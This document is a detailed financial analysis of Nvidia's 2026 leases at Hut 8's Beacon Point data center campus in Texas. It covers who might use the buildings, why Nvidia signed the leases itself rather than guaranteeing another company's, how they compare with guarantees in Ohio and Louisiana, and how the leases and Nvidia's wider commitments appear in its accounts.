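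That comparison is not conclusive, because leases drop out of the total once they begin. If $7.5bn of older leases had started between January and July, the total could include a new one worth $9.8bn. The $20bn of third-party leases is stronger evidence, because it matches the value of both buildings' leases together. If one building were for Nvidia, about $10bn of that figure would have to come from other leases. As of July, Nvidia almost certainly expected to pass on both halves of the campus. It could still use some of the space by renting chips from whoever runs the building, as it did from Lambda in 2025.

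A neocloud is a natural choice because Nvidia needs another company to run the machines. "We don't own a cloud ourselves," Kress said on the August call. She expected the total installed capacity of the neoclouds that work with Nvidia to grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2025 to 8 GW at the end of 2026. The second building's capacity would equal only 7% of that increase. CoreWeave and Nebius, two of Lambda's larger competitors, already had Vera Rubin systems running by November, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Either could probably fill the building with similar chips by 2028.

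Lambda could take the second building too, either for Anthropic or for another customer. It has an agreement with Microsoft, for example, to deploy tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. But the Anthropic contract accounts for the whole increase in Lambda's backlog between June and September, so Lambda probably had no second contract of that size by September, though it may have signed one since.

The main reason to think Anthropic might use the campus is how much computing it wants. In the months around the Lambda deal, it agreed to spend $45bn with the British neocloud Nscale, $50bn with Fluidstack and $45bn with Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its planned spending on computing totals up to $567bn (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The Energy Mag also describes Anthropic as a partner in Hut 8's River Bend project, where Fluidstack is the tenant. Two neighboring buildings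 would be convenient for a company that trains very large models, because the computers in both could work on the same job if the network between them were fast enough.

Kress may also have meant Anthropic in a remark she made in August. After describing Nvidia's arrangements for OpenAI, she said Nvidia would provide "selective credit enhancement" for nearly 2 GW of computing for another frontier lab. Credit enhancement means using a strong company's credit rating to help a weaker one obtain financing. Kress did not name the lab, but said it had also secured a lot of Nvidia computing without such help. Anthropic fits this description. It had several other large computing deals, Nvidia had invested in it, and the Lambda deal became public five days after her remark.

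If the lab is Anthropic, and if Nvidia counts its own leases as credit enhancement, the first building accounts for 352 MW of the total, or 500 MW if measured by utility capacity. The remaining 1.5 GW or so could easily include the second building, but it could also be at many other sites, including any where Nvidia guarantees a neocloud's lease. If Kress meant a different lab, that lab is also a candidate to use the building.

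There are reasons to doubt that Anthropic will take both halves. The sources for the August reports knew the price, length and capacity of the deal, and they described it as about 350 MW, six weeks after Hut 8 had announced the lease on the second building. If Anthropic had wanted the whole campus, that would have been the time to take it. Anthropic also buys from many suppliers and, according to Forlini, plans to set up its own data centers. It still looks more likely than any other single company to be the user, but the chance of a deal with one of the others is at least as high.

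Nvidia is unlikely to have trouble finding a user. The frontier AI developer whose lease Hut 8 (2026) announced in December appears to be renting directly, without Nvidia as an intermediary. It accepted a starting rent nearly 50% above Nvidia's for a site that already has power. If the second building is worth even a little more than Nvidia pays for it, Nvidia can offer it at cost and still give the user a bargain, or charge more and keep the difference.

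The first hall of that building is due in the second quarter of 2028. Nvidia expects its chips to remain in short supply until at least January 2028, so whoever takes the space will probably have to order equipment during 2027.

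## Why Nvidia signed the lease instead of guaranteeing someone else's

Nvidia could have filled Beacon Point's halls with its chips without becoming the tenant. It could have promised to cover the rent if another tenant defaulted, as Google did at Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana. It could also have promised to buy computing from whichever neocloud moved in, or invested in the company developing the site. By August 2026 it was doing all three elsewhere.

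Neither Nvidia nor Hut 8 has explained why Nvidia signed the Beacon Point lease itself instead of guaranteeing another company's. The most likely reason is that Nvidia could only guarantee the rent if another company was the tenant, and in May 2026 it may not yet have had one.

### Four ways to lend a credit rating

| Form of support | When Nvidia pays | What it controls | What it receives besides chip sales |
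|---|---|---|---|
| A lease that it later passes on | From the day the building opens, until someone else takes over the rent | Who uses the building, at least at first | Any profit on the rent |
| A guarantee of a customer's lease | Only if the customer defaults | Whatever the contract grants, such as a ban on rival chips | Possibly a fee or other concessions |
| A promise to buy cloud capacity | When the neocloud cannot sell the capacity to others | The use of whatever it pays for | A share of the neocloud's revenue |
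| An investment in the developer | At the start | Little, unless the stake is large | A share of the developer's profits |

An investment by Nvidia would have helped Beacon Point the least. Nvidia does make such investments, and in July it held $3.3bn of stakes in what its quarterly report calls "infrastructure financiers". But Beacon Point's lenders rely on the rent, which a shareholder does not owe. To replace the $4.25bn of debt that its lease made possible, Nvidia would have had to put in billions of dollars of its own before the building opened.

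Nvidia may also take stakes as payment for its support. In the quarter when Hut 8 announced both leases, Nvidia received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, in listed companies that it does not name. The warrants were worth $824m at the end of July. Nvidia has delayed recording most of the benefit, as a company might do if the warrants were payment for something it had not yet delivered. There is no known connection between the warrants and Hut 8.

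Guarantees are closer to what Nvidia did at Beacon Point. Nvidia had already promised to cover up to $3.5bn of neoclouds' data center rents. The neoclouds have put $712m in escrow as security, about a fifth of Nvidia's exposure, which shrinks as they pay their landlords over five to seven years. A guarantee that short would have been little use to Hut 8's lenders, because it would have run out by 2034 and the notes on the first building mature in 2042.

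### The guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to a much larger and longer guarantee at the Portsmouth campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing the site, and an affiliate of OpenAI will rent about 4.25 GW of IT capacity there on 20-year leases. Nvidia promises to cover part of what the affiliate owes, up to $105bn in total.

The SB Energy campus has nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first to open in fiscal 2029. Each guarantee generally takes effect only when SB Energy has the building ready for service and the lease begins, so Nvidia owes nothing on a building that SB Energy never finishes. After a lease begins, Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults in certain ways, and then it covers only defined portions of the lease and power payments.

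Nvidia's exposure rises as each phase opens, and the guarantee on that phase then falls over its 20 years. If the nine phases are equal, one opens every six months, and each guarantee declines in a straight line, the average phase would be two years old when the last one opens. Its guarantee would have fallen by a tenth, so Nvidia's exposure would peak at about $95bn. The real schedule may be quite different.

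The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the contract as a residual value guaranty. Normally, the parties to such a guaranty set a minimum value for an asset, and the guarantor makes up the difference if the owner ends up with less. Here the minimum is calculated from the costs of the data centers, the power supply and the transmission lines. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would probably compensate the landlord for a loss calculated by formula rather than take over the monthly rent. Nvidia would then owe less if a new tenant paid well for the site.

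The guarantees end when the leases do, or sooner if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia may also support roughly another 3.8 GW as the site grows, but it is not obligated to.

In exchange, the campus will hold only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. This exclusivity could be worth more to Nvidia than the first order of chips. As Kress pointed out on Nvidia's August call, the site lasts much longer than the computers, so OpenAI can replace them several times over 20 years. Under the lease's exclusivity terms, the replacements should also come from Nvidia.

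The $105bn cap in Ohio works out at $24.7bn per gigawatt of IT capacity, and the rent at Beacon Point at $27.8bn. The two commitments are similar in size per gigawatt, although the Ohio figure covers a longer period and includes some power costs. The main difference is that Nvidia must pay the Beacon Point rent from the opening unless someone else does, whereas in Ohio it pays only if OpenAI fails to.

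### Promising to buy the capacity

Nvidia's agreements with neoclouds solve a different problem. A lender to a new data center usually wants one customer to commit to the whole building for years. A neocloud would often prefer to serve many customers on shorter contracts at higher prices, but few lenders would finance a building before it has found those customers.

Nvidia's take-or-pay commitment is a promise to pay for part of the capacity whether or not it is used, which gives the neocloud a minimum revenue that a bank can lend against. Kress said Nvidia would be "paid twice", once for the hardware and again through its share of the revenue above that minimum.

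In an invented example, a data center could earn $1bn a year if full, and Nvidia guarantees $600m of it. If outside customers pay $400m, Nvidia pays the missing $200m and may use the idle machines for its own research. If they pay $900m, Nvidia pays nothing and receives a share of the $300m above the guaranteed amount. With a 20% share, also invented, it would receive $60m.

Under these commitments, the neocloud can stop serving Nvidia whenever others offer better rates, according to Nvidia's quarterly report. Nvidia therefore gets the capacity mainly when nobody else wants it, which is also when Nvidia's chips would be hardest to sell. The commitments typically last six years and totaled $36bn in July.

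Such a promise could have supported Lambda's borrowing for the computers at Beacon Point. But it would have been a poor substitute for the lease, because Hut 8 needed 15 years of rent and Nvidia's commitments usually last six years. Nvidia would also need a neocloud to sign a capacity agreement with.

### Google's guarantee at River Bend

River Bend is the best evidence that Hut 8 would have accepted a guarantee. In December 2025, Hut 8 signed a 15-year, $7.0bn lease there for 245 MW of IT capacity (Hut 8, 2025). The tenant is Fluidstack, a cloud company without the credit to support such a lease alone, and Google guarantees the rent for all 15 years. The guarantee also covers "pass-through" obligations, the costs a landlord passes on to its tenant, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*. Anthropic is the user, according to Faisal's *Hut 8 Signs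 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (2026).

The arrangement at River Bend is much like the one reported at Beacon Point, except that the tenant at River Bend is the cloud company, whose rent Google guarantees. Nvidia is the tenant at Beacon Point, and the cloud company came later.

The difference between signing a lease and guaranteeing it hardly matters to the landlord. Rent starts at about $1.54m per megawatt of IT capacity at River Bend, where Google guarantees the lease, and $1.50m at Beacon Point, and it rises 3% a year at both. When Hut 8 signed the River Bend lease, RTTNews reported that the company expected to borrow up to 85% of the project's cost. It eventually borrowed 95%, at a spread over government bonds only slightly higher than Beacon Point's. If Nvidia had guaranteed a lease in Lambda's name on terms like Google's, Hut 8 could almost certainly have built the same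 building.

### What a lease offers that a guarantee does not

In its quarterly report, Nvidia gives general reasons for helping customers obtain sites. It says a shortage of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its sales. It argues that neoclouds and AI labs have plenty of demand but cannot yet sign long infrastructure contracts or borrow at investment-grade rates. Nvidia compares securing sites to securing components, and expects to concentrate on "exceptional sites". It says large cloud companies will continue to find their own. These passages do not mention Beacon Point by name.

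Weak credit explains why Nvidia had to help, but not why it signed the lease itself. OpenAI's credit is too weak to support the Ohio leases alone, and Nvidia guaranteed those leases instead of signing them.

Scarcity and timing explain more. Huang told analysts in August that a company often has to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead. When Hut 8 had 1,000 MW of grid capacity to lease, Nvidia could sign immediately and look for a user afterward, whereas a guarantee would have required another company to sign the lease. The Lambda deal became public nearly four months after the first lease, which proves little by itself, because Anthropic may have been negotiating all along. But Nvidia then leased the second building too, which still has no known user.

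Acting early has a price. Each finished building without a user would cost Nvidia about $44m a month.

A lease can also give Nvidia more control over the space if the company using it fails. If Nvidia sublets to Lambda and Lambda stops paying, Nvidia can normally end the sublease and bring in another customer. As a guarantor, Nvidia would have no automatic right to the space. The landlord would choose the next tenant, and Nvidia would pay for whatever losses its guarantee covered.

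Leasing Beacon Point lets Nvidia keep out rival chips, a motive it does not state. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic is one of their largest users. Google's guarantee at River Bend would make most sense if those chips were going there. The guarantee, made five months before the first Beacon Point lease, showed that Google would support a neocloud at one of Hut 8's sites. Google could presumably have done the same in Texas.

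Any expansion at River Bend may already be promised to the same group. Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack, reports in *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025) that Fluidstack has a right of first offer on up to 1,000 MW of additional IT capacity there if the power supply expands. Such a right would require Hut 8 to approach Fluidstack before offering the space to others. Beacon Point was the campus where Hut 8 could still offer a large block of power to anyone.

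On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked why Nvidia was investing so much in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own chips. Huang answered that he had "100% confidence" they would use Nvidia's chips for a long time. The Ohio contract is better evidence than his answer, because Nvidia asked for exclusivity in that contract and got it.

Still, Ohio also shows that Nvidia can keep out rival chips and support a weak borrower without signing a lease. But a guarantee could not have secured a site that had no tenant, so the best explanation for the lease is that Nvidia wanted to secure Beacon Point early. Keeping the site from Google may well have made Nvidia more eager, but that remains an inference.

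### Chip revenue against rent

At Nvidia's figure of about $40bn per gigawatt for Vera Rubin systems, Beacon Point's IT capacity would bring it revenue of

0.704 GW × $40bn = about $28bn

each time someone fills the campus with new Nvidia equipment. The rent for both buildings is $19.6bn over 15 years. If Nvidia's gigawatts refer to utility capacity, the campus counts as a full gigawatt and the equipment brings in $40bn.

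Comparing the rent with revenue makes the lease look better than it is, because revenue doesn't account for the cost of making the chips. Nvidia expects to keep 72% to 73% of its revenue as gross profit in fiscal 2028, which would be about $20.4bn on $28bn of sales. The total rent also overstates the lease's cost, because much of it is due in the 2030s and 2040s. Discounted at 5%, close to the interest rate on Nvidia's ten-year bonds, the rent on the two buildings is worth about $13.2bn when they open.

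If all goes well, Nvidia passes on the rent and keeps the whole $20.4bn. But it would have sold some of those chips anyway. While chips are scarce, sending racks to Beacon Point means sending fewer to other customers, so the lease adds almost nothing to Nvidia's total sales. The lease pays off only if buildings with power become scarcer than chips.

The table shows how much Nvidia's gain or loss from one generation of equipment depends on this, with rent valued as of the date each building opens.

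| What happens to the rent | All the chip sales are extra | A quarter of them are extra |
|---|---|---|
| Users pay it for 15 years | +$20.4bn | +$5.1bn |
| Users leave after six years and nobody replaces them | +$12.9bn | −$2.4bn |
| Nobody ever moves in | −$13.2bn | −$13.2bn |

(The figures assume that Nvidia passes the rent on at cost. They leave out tax, the property costs that the tenant bears under a triple-net lease, and any profit from later generations of chips.)

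The second row matters because Anthropic's reported contract lasts six years, while the leases last 15. About 65% of the rent is due after the sixth year. If no one replaced the first users, Nvidia would lose money on the first generation unless at least roughly 37% of its chip sales at the campus were sales it could not have made elsewhere.

Someone will probably want the building in 2034, because the site has 1,000 MW of grid power. If new users fill it with Nvidia equipment in the 2030s, Nvidia earns the chip profit a second time. Its revenue per gigawatt has more than doubled in two generations, from $18bn to $40bn, and Huang expects it to keep rising. He may be right, but users in 2034 will also have other chips to choose from. Nvidia can require them to use its chips only if it still controls the building or has written exclusivity into the deal.

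Nvidia's orders suggest it expects to have many more chips to sell by then. As of July, it had promised suppliers $88bn for fiscal 2029. If those were its only production costs and its margin stayed at 72% to 73%, they would support about $320bn of sales, enough to fill 8 GW of data centers with Vera Rubin systems. Beacon Point could hold about 9% of those systems. Chips are hard to sell without a powered building to put them in, so the lease may be valuable partly as insurance against Nvidia being unable to sell what it has ordered.

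The lease can help Nvidia even while chips are in short supply, because it influences who gets them. Large cloud companies accounted for 55% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the July quarter, and several of them design their own chips. A neocloud such as Lambda, which uses only Nvidia chips, depends more on Nvidia. Huang made a similar point when he said that buyers outside the big clouds "don't buy custom chips".

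### Why the lab did not sign the lease itself

Anthropic could have rented the building from Hut 8, perhaps with Nvidia's guarantee, as OpenAI is doing in Ohio. It would then have had to commit to 15 years and buy $14bn to $20bn of Nvidia equipment for each building. Its deal with Lambda suggests that it preferred to commit to six years and leave the purchase to Lambda, even though it pays far more per megawatt. Under that deal, Anthropic does not have to raise the money first or find a use for the building in the 2030s.

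A lab's credit would have been an obstacle too. Kress said in August that the labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. If a lab had signed the lease alone, Hut 8 would probably have had to sell its notes as junk bonds, or at least pay more interest on them.

In December, however, seven months after the first Beacon Point lease, a "developer of frontier AI models" signed an 18-year lease directly with Hut 8. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reports that Hut 8 did not disclose the tenant, the location or the equipment supplier. Neither EconoTimes nor Faisal mentions a guarantor.

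The description also fits Google and Meta, which develop frontier models and have excellent credit, so it does not prove that a lab with weak credit can now rent a data center unaided. Still, Hut 8 included the tenant's high credit rating in its headline points for Beacon Point, and the reports of the December lease contain nothing similar. The December tenant may well be a lab that Hut 8 judged able to pay the rent.

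Averaged over the base term, the rent per megawatt of utility capacity is 53% higher than at Beacon Point. Part of that gap comes from the longer term, which includes three more annual increases. Comparing first-year rents removes this effect and leaves a gap of 46%.

Another recent lease suggests that rents in general have not risen that much. In November the developer Applied Digital let 150 MW of IT capacity to an investment-grade cloud company for $5.4bn over 18 years (Faisal, 2026, *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*). The lease's maximum value of $12.7bn over 33 years fits a 3% annual rent increase almost exactly, so its rent can go in the same table. Hut 8 gives only utility capacity for the December lease, so the range below uses the ratios of IT to utility capacity at its other two campuses.

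| Lease | Signed | Credit behind the rent | First space due | First-year rent per MW of IT capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend | December 2025 | Google's guarantee | Q2 2027 | $1.54m |
| Beacon Point | May and July 2026 | Reportedly Nvidia | Q3 2027 | $1.50m |
| Applied Digital | November 2026 | Large cloud company | First half of 2028 | $1.54m |
| Hut 8's December lease | December 2026 | AI developer, rating unknown | Q2 2027 | $2.1m to $2.2m |

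Three leases backed by strong credit have starting rents within 3% of one another, although the earliest and latest are almost a year apart. Nvidia therefore seems to have paid the going rate at Beacon Point. Nvidia can ask a higher rent from a user who is in a hurry or has weak credit, but the December rent is a poor guide to what any user would pay.

Some of the extra rent in December probably covers extra costs. Reuters' *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026) reports that Hut 8 agreed on the same day to pay American Bitcoin up to $460m for rights to mining sites. Hut 8 also gave notice for the removal of about 200 MW of mining machines, according to secwatch.observer. The AI developer is renting about 200 MW that is already connected. These are very probably the same megawatts, though Hut 8 has not said so.

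The first Beacon Point building probably costs about $4.5bn, so its first-year rent is 11.7% of its cost. If Hut 8 wants the same return on the $460m it spends to clear the miners, that is about $54m a year. The December tenant pays about $97m a year more than it would at Beacon Point's rate, so by this rough estimate the clearing costs could account for a little over half the difference. The true share may be smaller if some of the $460m pays for rights to other capacity.

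Differences between the buildings themselves are harder to measure. A Hut 8 affiliate is designing and building the December project, so the rent may have to cover a margin that would otherwise go to an outside contractor. The developer may also have asked for more equipment than a Beacon Point building includes. But the site already has power, which should save money on the grid connection.

The rest is probably a premium for speed, weaker credit or both. Hut 8 aims to finish within about seven months of signing. At the price Anthropic reportedly pays Lambda, the December site would supply about $196m of computing a month, so a year's extra rent would cost about as much as two weeks of computing. A lab short of computing might readily pay that. Huang also said in August that two of the labs would probably go public soon, which would give them more money to back their own leases.

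By late 2026, a lab could perhaps rent a powered site without Nvidia's help if it accepted a higher rent and an 18-year commitment. But in May, when Beacon Point had 352 MW on offer and its first hall was more than a year from opening, Nvidia could probably commit faster and more cheaply than any lab.

### Who owes the rent after Nvidia passes the lease on

Nvidia expects to "reassign" its third-party leases. The contract determines whether Nvidia would still have to pay after that, but ordinary US lease law gives a starting point.

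After an assignment, the new tenant owes the rent directly to the landlord, but the original tenant remains liable under its own contract unless the landlord releases it. If Nvidia assigned a lease to Lambda without a release and Lambda stopped paying, Hut 8's project company could demand the rent from Nvidia. Nvidia would then be in nearly the same position as if it had guaranteed Lambda's lease.

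Under a sublease, Nvidia would still owe Hut 8 the full rent, and the subtenant would normally owe money only to Nvidia. Nvidia would also keep the options to extend, which would pass to the new tenant in an assignment. A sublease therefore suits Nvidia better if it wants to choose who uses Beacon Point in the 2030s, but it will prefer an assignment if it mainly wants the leases off its books. Nvidia may be using "reassign" loosely to cover both.

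In Texas, a tenant may not rent its space to someone else without the landlord's consent unless the lease allows it. Given its size and its plan to pass the buildings on, Nvidia probably negotiated that permission in advance. A full release from the lease would be much harder to get, because Hut 8's noteholders lent against Nvidia's credit, which is much stronger than Lambda's. Hut 8 would have little reason to agree unless the replacement tenant was also a strong company or brought a strong guarantor. The Ohio guarantee similarly ends if OpenAI's own credit rating becomes good enough.

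A subtenant's bankruptcy would make Nvidia's remaining liability more serious. A bankrupt company in the United States can abandon a lease, and the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. If Lambda were Nvidia's subtenant and went bankrupt early in the lease, Nvidia could claim only a small part of the lost rent from Lambda but would still owe Hut 8 rent for the rest of the 15 years.

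Nvidia could reduce the loss by finding another user. If it abandoned a building instead, Texas law would require the landlord to make a reasonable effort to find a new tenant, whose rent would reduce what Nvidia owed. Either way, the loss would shrink most if other companies were looking for powered buildings, and much less if Lambda had failed because demand for AI computing had fallen everywhere.

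## How much Nvidia has committed and where it appears in the accounts

Beacon Point accounts for less than 5% of the future payments Nvidia was committed to at the end of July 2026. In the notes to its quarterly report, Nvidia lists seven kinds of these payments, which total $422bn before any guarantees. Almost none of this was on its balance sheet, where total liabilities were $91bn.

| Due in fiscal year ($bn) | Rest of 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 and after | Total |
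|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | 92 | 87 | 88 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 279 |
| Cloud services for its own research | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 29 |
| Data center leases for its own use | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 |
| Equity investments | 18 | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 25 |
| Capital spending | 7 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 8 |
| AI cloud agreements | – | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 36 |
| Data center leases for third parties | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
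| Total | 120 | 106 | 107 | 24 | 17 | 48 | 422 |

About two-thirds of the total is for supplies, mainly memory and manufacturing capacity, and nearly all of that is due by January 2029. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements until it places firm orders, though it may have to pay for changes.

The cloud services are computing power that Nvidia rents to develop its open AI models and its software for self-driving cars. This category probably includes the chips it rents back from Lambda under the 2025 deal, since they were for its own researchers. The leases for its own use start on various dates up to fiscal 2033 and last up to 20 years, so most of the rent is due after January 2031.

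Nvidia has conditionally promised the equity money to AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. The AI cloud agreements are its take-or-pay commitments to neoclouds, and the third-party leases are very probably those for Beacon Point.

### Growth since January

The table below compares these figures with January's and, for two lines, October's. The July figure for guarantees includes the Ohio deal, which Nvidia signed in August and disclosed in the same report.

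| | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | $95.2bn | $279bn | $390bn |
| Cloud services for its own research | $27.0bn | $29bn | – |
| Leases not yet commenced, own use and third party | $22.7bn | $45bn | – |
| Guarantees | $3.5bn | $108.5bn | $118bn |

The January figures for supply and cloud services come from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. The October supply figure comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports the guarantees.

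Nvidia's supply orders have grown much faster than its business. At the end of April they stood at $119bn, a little under six times its cost of sales for that quarter. They rose to almost twelve times the quarterly cost by July and more than thirteen times by October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for a rise of almost $250bn in one quarter, mostly for memory. Nvidia's own figures show smaller increases of $160bn in the July quarter and $111bn in the October quarter.

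The rent Nvidia had promised to pay on buildings that were not yet open almost doubled between January and July. In January, these future leases were mainly for research space. Nearly all of the increase came from $20bn of third-party leases, which may be for the Beacon Point campus in Texas.

Nvidia's guarantees hardly changed between January and July. The Ohio deal then added $105bn, and by October the total had risen by another $9.5bn. Ohio still accounts for $105bn of the total, so Nvidia's other guarantees must have risen from $3.5bn to about $13bn in three months.

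The available October figures cover only supply and guarantees, so it is unclear whether the third-party leases grew, shrank or passed to a new tenant that quarter. Nvidia could have assigned the first Beacon Point lease to Lambda once Anthropic had agreed to use the space. If it did and remained liable for the rent, up to $9.8bn would have moved from the lease line to the guarantees. The $9.5bn increase in guarantees is close to that, but a guarantee can be almost any size, and this one could easily be for a different site. Kress said in August that Nvidia would support nearly 2 GW of computing for a second frontier lab, which is a more obvious source of new guarantees.

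### What happens when the building opens

Under US accounting rules, a tenant does not record a lease on its balance sheet until the lease commences, because neither side has delivered anything before then. Hut 8 has not handed over a building at Beacon Point, and its tenant would not normally owe rent on a building that never opened.

The rules make an exception for a tenant that controls the building during construction. They treat that tenant as the owner, and it has to record the building as work proceeds. A customer that helps shape the design, as Beacon Point's did, has to consider whether this applies. Nvidia classes its third-party leases as not commenced, so it presumably decided that it did not control the site.

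When the lease commences, Nvidia records a liability equal to the present value of the fixed rent, and an asset of about the same size for its right to use the building. The liability includes the 3% annual increases because the contract fixes them in advance. It includes the option years only if Nvidia is reasonably certain to use them, which would be hard to argue 15 years ahead. It generally excludes property tax, insurance and maintenance if the amounts vary, and Nvidia would expense them as they arise.

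Present value depends on the discount rate, which is usually what the tenant would pay to borrow a similar amount against collateral for a similar period. Nvidia's ten-year bonds from June 2026 cost it 5.01% a year and its 20-year bonds 5.61%. The average dollar of rent falls due about eight and a half years after the opening, so 5% is a reasonable rate. With first-year rent of $527m and each year's rent due at the end of the year, the value of one lease on opening day is

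$527m / (0.05 − 0.03) × (1 − (1.03 / 1.05)^15), or about $6.6bn.

Rent of $9.8bn per building therefore becomes a liability of $6.6bn per building, or $13.2bn for the campus. Discounted back to July 2026, when neither building was close to opening, the two leases were worth about $12.3bn. The result is not very sensitive to the discount rate. The opening-day value for both buildings would be $14.2bn at 4% and $11.5bn at 7%.

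Adding $13.2bn would have raised Nvidia's total liabilities in July by about 14%. Its lease liabilities would rise by a much larger percentage, because the long-term portion for the buildings it already occupied was only $3.9bn in April. The increase would probably come in steps, since the halls open one after another and Nvidia may have to record the liability for each when it gets access.

In the first full year at one building, interest at 5% would add $330m to the liability and rent would reduce it by $527m, leaving about $6.4bn. How Nvidia reports the cost depends on whether the lease is an operating lease or a finance lease. With an operating lease, the reported cost is the same each year, in this case $653m. A finance lease is treated more like a purchase with borrowed money, so the tenant reports depreciation and interest separately. Interest is highest at the start, so the annual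 cost would fall from $770m in the first year to about $480m in the last. The total over 15 years is $9.8bn either way.

The Beacon Point lease could well be a finance lease. Under one of the tests, a lease is a finance lease if the present value of the rent amounts to substantially all of the property's fair value, and companies commonly use 90% as the threshold. The first building probably costs about $4.5bn to construct, well below the $6.6bn present value of its rent. To avoid being a finance lease under that test, the building would have to be worth more than about $7.3bn. That is possible, because a new building with 500 MW of grid power may be worth far more than it cost. Nvidia will have to make that judgment when the building opens, if it is still the tenant.

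### How passing on the lease changes the accounts

The way Nvidia passes on a lease makes a large difference to what appears in its accounts. For one Beacon Point building, the possibilities are roughly these:

| Situation | On Nvidia's balance sheet | Elsewhere in its accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Building not yet open | Nothing | A $9.8bn commitment in the notes |
| Building open, Nvidia is the tenant | An asset and a liability of about $6.6bn each | The cost of the lease, every year |
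| Nvidia sublets | The liability stays | The cost of the lease, and the subtenant's rent as income |
| Nvidia assigns the lease but stays liable | A liability for the guarantee, probably small | The maximum exposure, in the notes |
| Nvidia assigns the lease and Hut 8 releases it | Nothing | Nothing |

If Nvidia sublet to Lambda for less than its own rent, it might have to write down the asset. If the sublease ran for most of the building's useful life or covered most of its value, Nvidia would replace the asset with a receivable from Lambda. A sublease that matched Anthropic's six-year contract would probably be too short for that.

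If Nvidia assigns a lease before the building opens, the $6.6bn will never appear on its balance sheet. The first hall is due in the third quarter of 2027, so Nvidia has several months to find a replacement tenant if it has not already found one.

If Nvidia assigned the lease without being released from it, Nvidia would still have to pay if the new tenant did not. Its accounts would show a small liability, whereas a sublease would have left one of $6.6bn, although Nvidia could lose nearly the same amount in either case. The maximum exposure disclosed in the notes would be a better measure of the risk.

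### How Nvidia values a guarantee

A guarantee's maximum is the most Nvidia could have to pay. Its value in the accounts is closer to what Nvidia might expect to pay, which depends on the chance of a default and how much Nvidia could recover afterward.

Nvidia treats its July guarantees of neoclouds' leases as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. It has to estimate their fair value every quarter and report any change as a gain or loss in "other income". The most Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantees was $3.5bn in July, but it described their fair value as not significant.

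A rough calculation shows how that can happen. The neoclouds' $712m in escrow reduces the exposure to about $2.8bn. Using made-up percentages, if there were a 10% chance that Nvidia had to pay, and it then lost half of the $2.8bn, the expected loss would be $140m. That would be negligible for a company that earned $59.7bn in the quarter.

The same percentages would give an expected loss of about $5.3bn on the $105bn of guarantees in Ohio, which Nvidia could not easily call insignificant. But those guarantees start to take effect only in fiscal 2029, and Nvidia may account for them under the general rules for guarantees instead of as derivatives. It would then record an initial value and a reserve for expected losses, without revaluing the whole contract each quarter.

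Under either method, Nvidia could have to record a loss if OpenAI's credit worsened, well before OpenAI missed a payment. If the chance of default in the example rose from 10% to 40%, the expected loss would rise from $5.3bn to $21bn.

Nvidia may also choose to take over a lease it has guaranteed if the neocloud defaults and the escrow is not enough. It could then use the space itself or sublet it, and the rent would go onto its balance sheet, as it does for its other leases.

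### Which figures can be added together

The $530bn in Tom's Hardware's headline matches the sum of the seven lines in July plus the guarantees. Guarantees are only about a fifth of that total, although the headline calls all of it "financial guarantees". More than half is supply orders, which are a different kind of obligation.

Nvidia sells its products for several times what they cost to make. At the gross margin it expects in fiscal 2028, the $390bn of supplies on order in October would support about $1.4tn of sales, or roughly three years of revenue at October's pace. Nvidia loses money on these orders only if it cannot sell the products for more than they cost, or has to pay for supplies it no longer needs.

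Nvidia has to recognize such losses before the goods arrive. In the first half of fiscal 2026 it recorded a $3.1bn cost for purchase commitments beyond what it expected to need. In the same period of fiscal 2027 the cost was $501m, which is small compared with the $279bn it has on order.

Nvidia receives shares for its $25bn of equity investments, which it can keep or sell. The shares may lose value, but Nvidia would lose the full $25bn only if its shares in every company became worthless.

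Nvidia's rent commitments are more certain than its AI cloud agreements. Once a building opens, Nvidia owes the rent whether or not it needs the space, so the two lease lines can reasonably be added together as $45bn of undiscounted rent. Adding the $36bn of AI cloud agreements to that total needs a qualification, because that commitment falls whenever another customer takes the capacity.

A more useful total for Nvidia's support of its customers combines the AI cloud agreements, the third-party leases and the guarantees. It was $164.5bn in July. Updating the guarantees to October's figure and leaving the other two unchanged gives $174bn, which may explain The Information's headline, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. If so, "neoclouds" is misleading, because $105bn of the total supports OpenAI's leases in Ohio. The $174bn is also a maximum, which Nvidia would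 pay only if OpenAI and the neoclouds defaulted on everything Nvidia had guaranteed, nobody else bought the cloud capacity and no one took over the rent at Beacon Point.

Two days after its $530bn story, Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540bn (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The two totals cannot cover the same items, because supply orders had grown by $111bn since July and guarantees by $9.5bn. Counting the same items as the $530bn total would give about $650bn if nothing else had changed.

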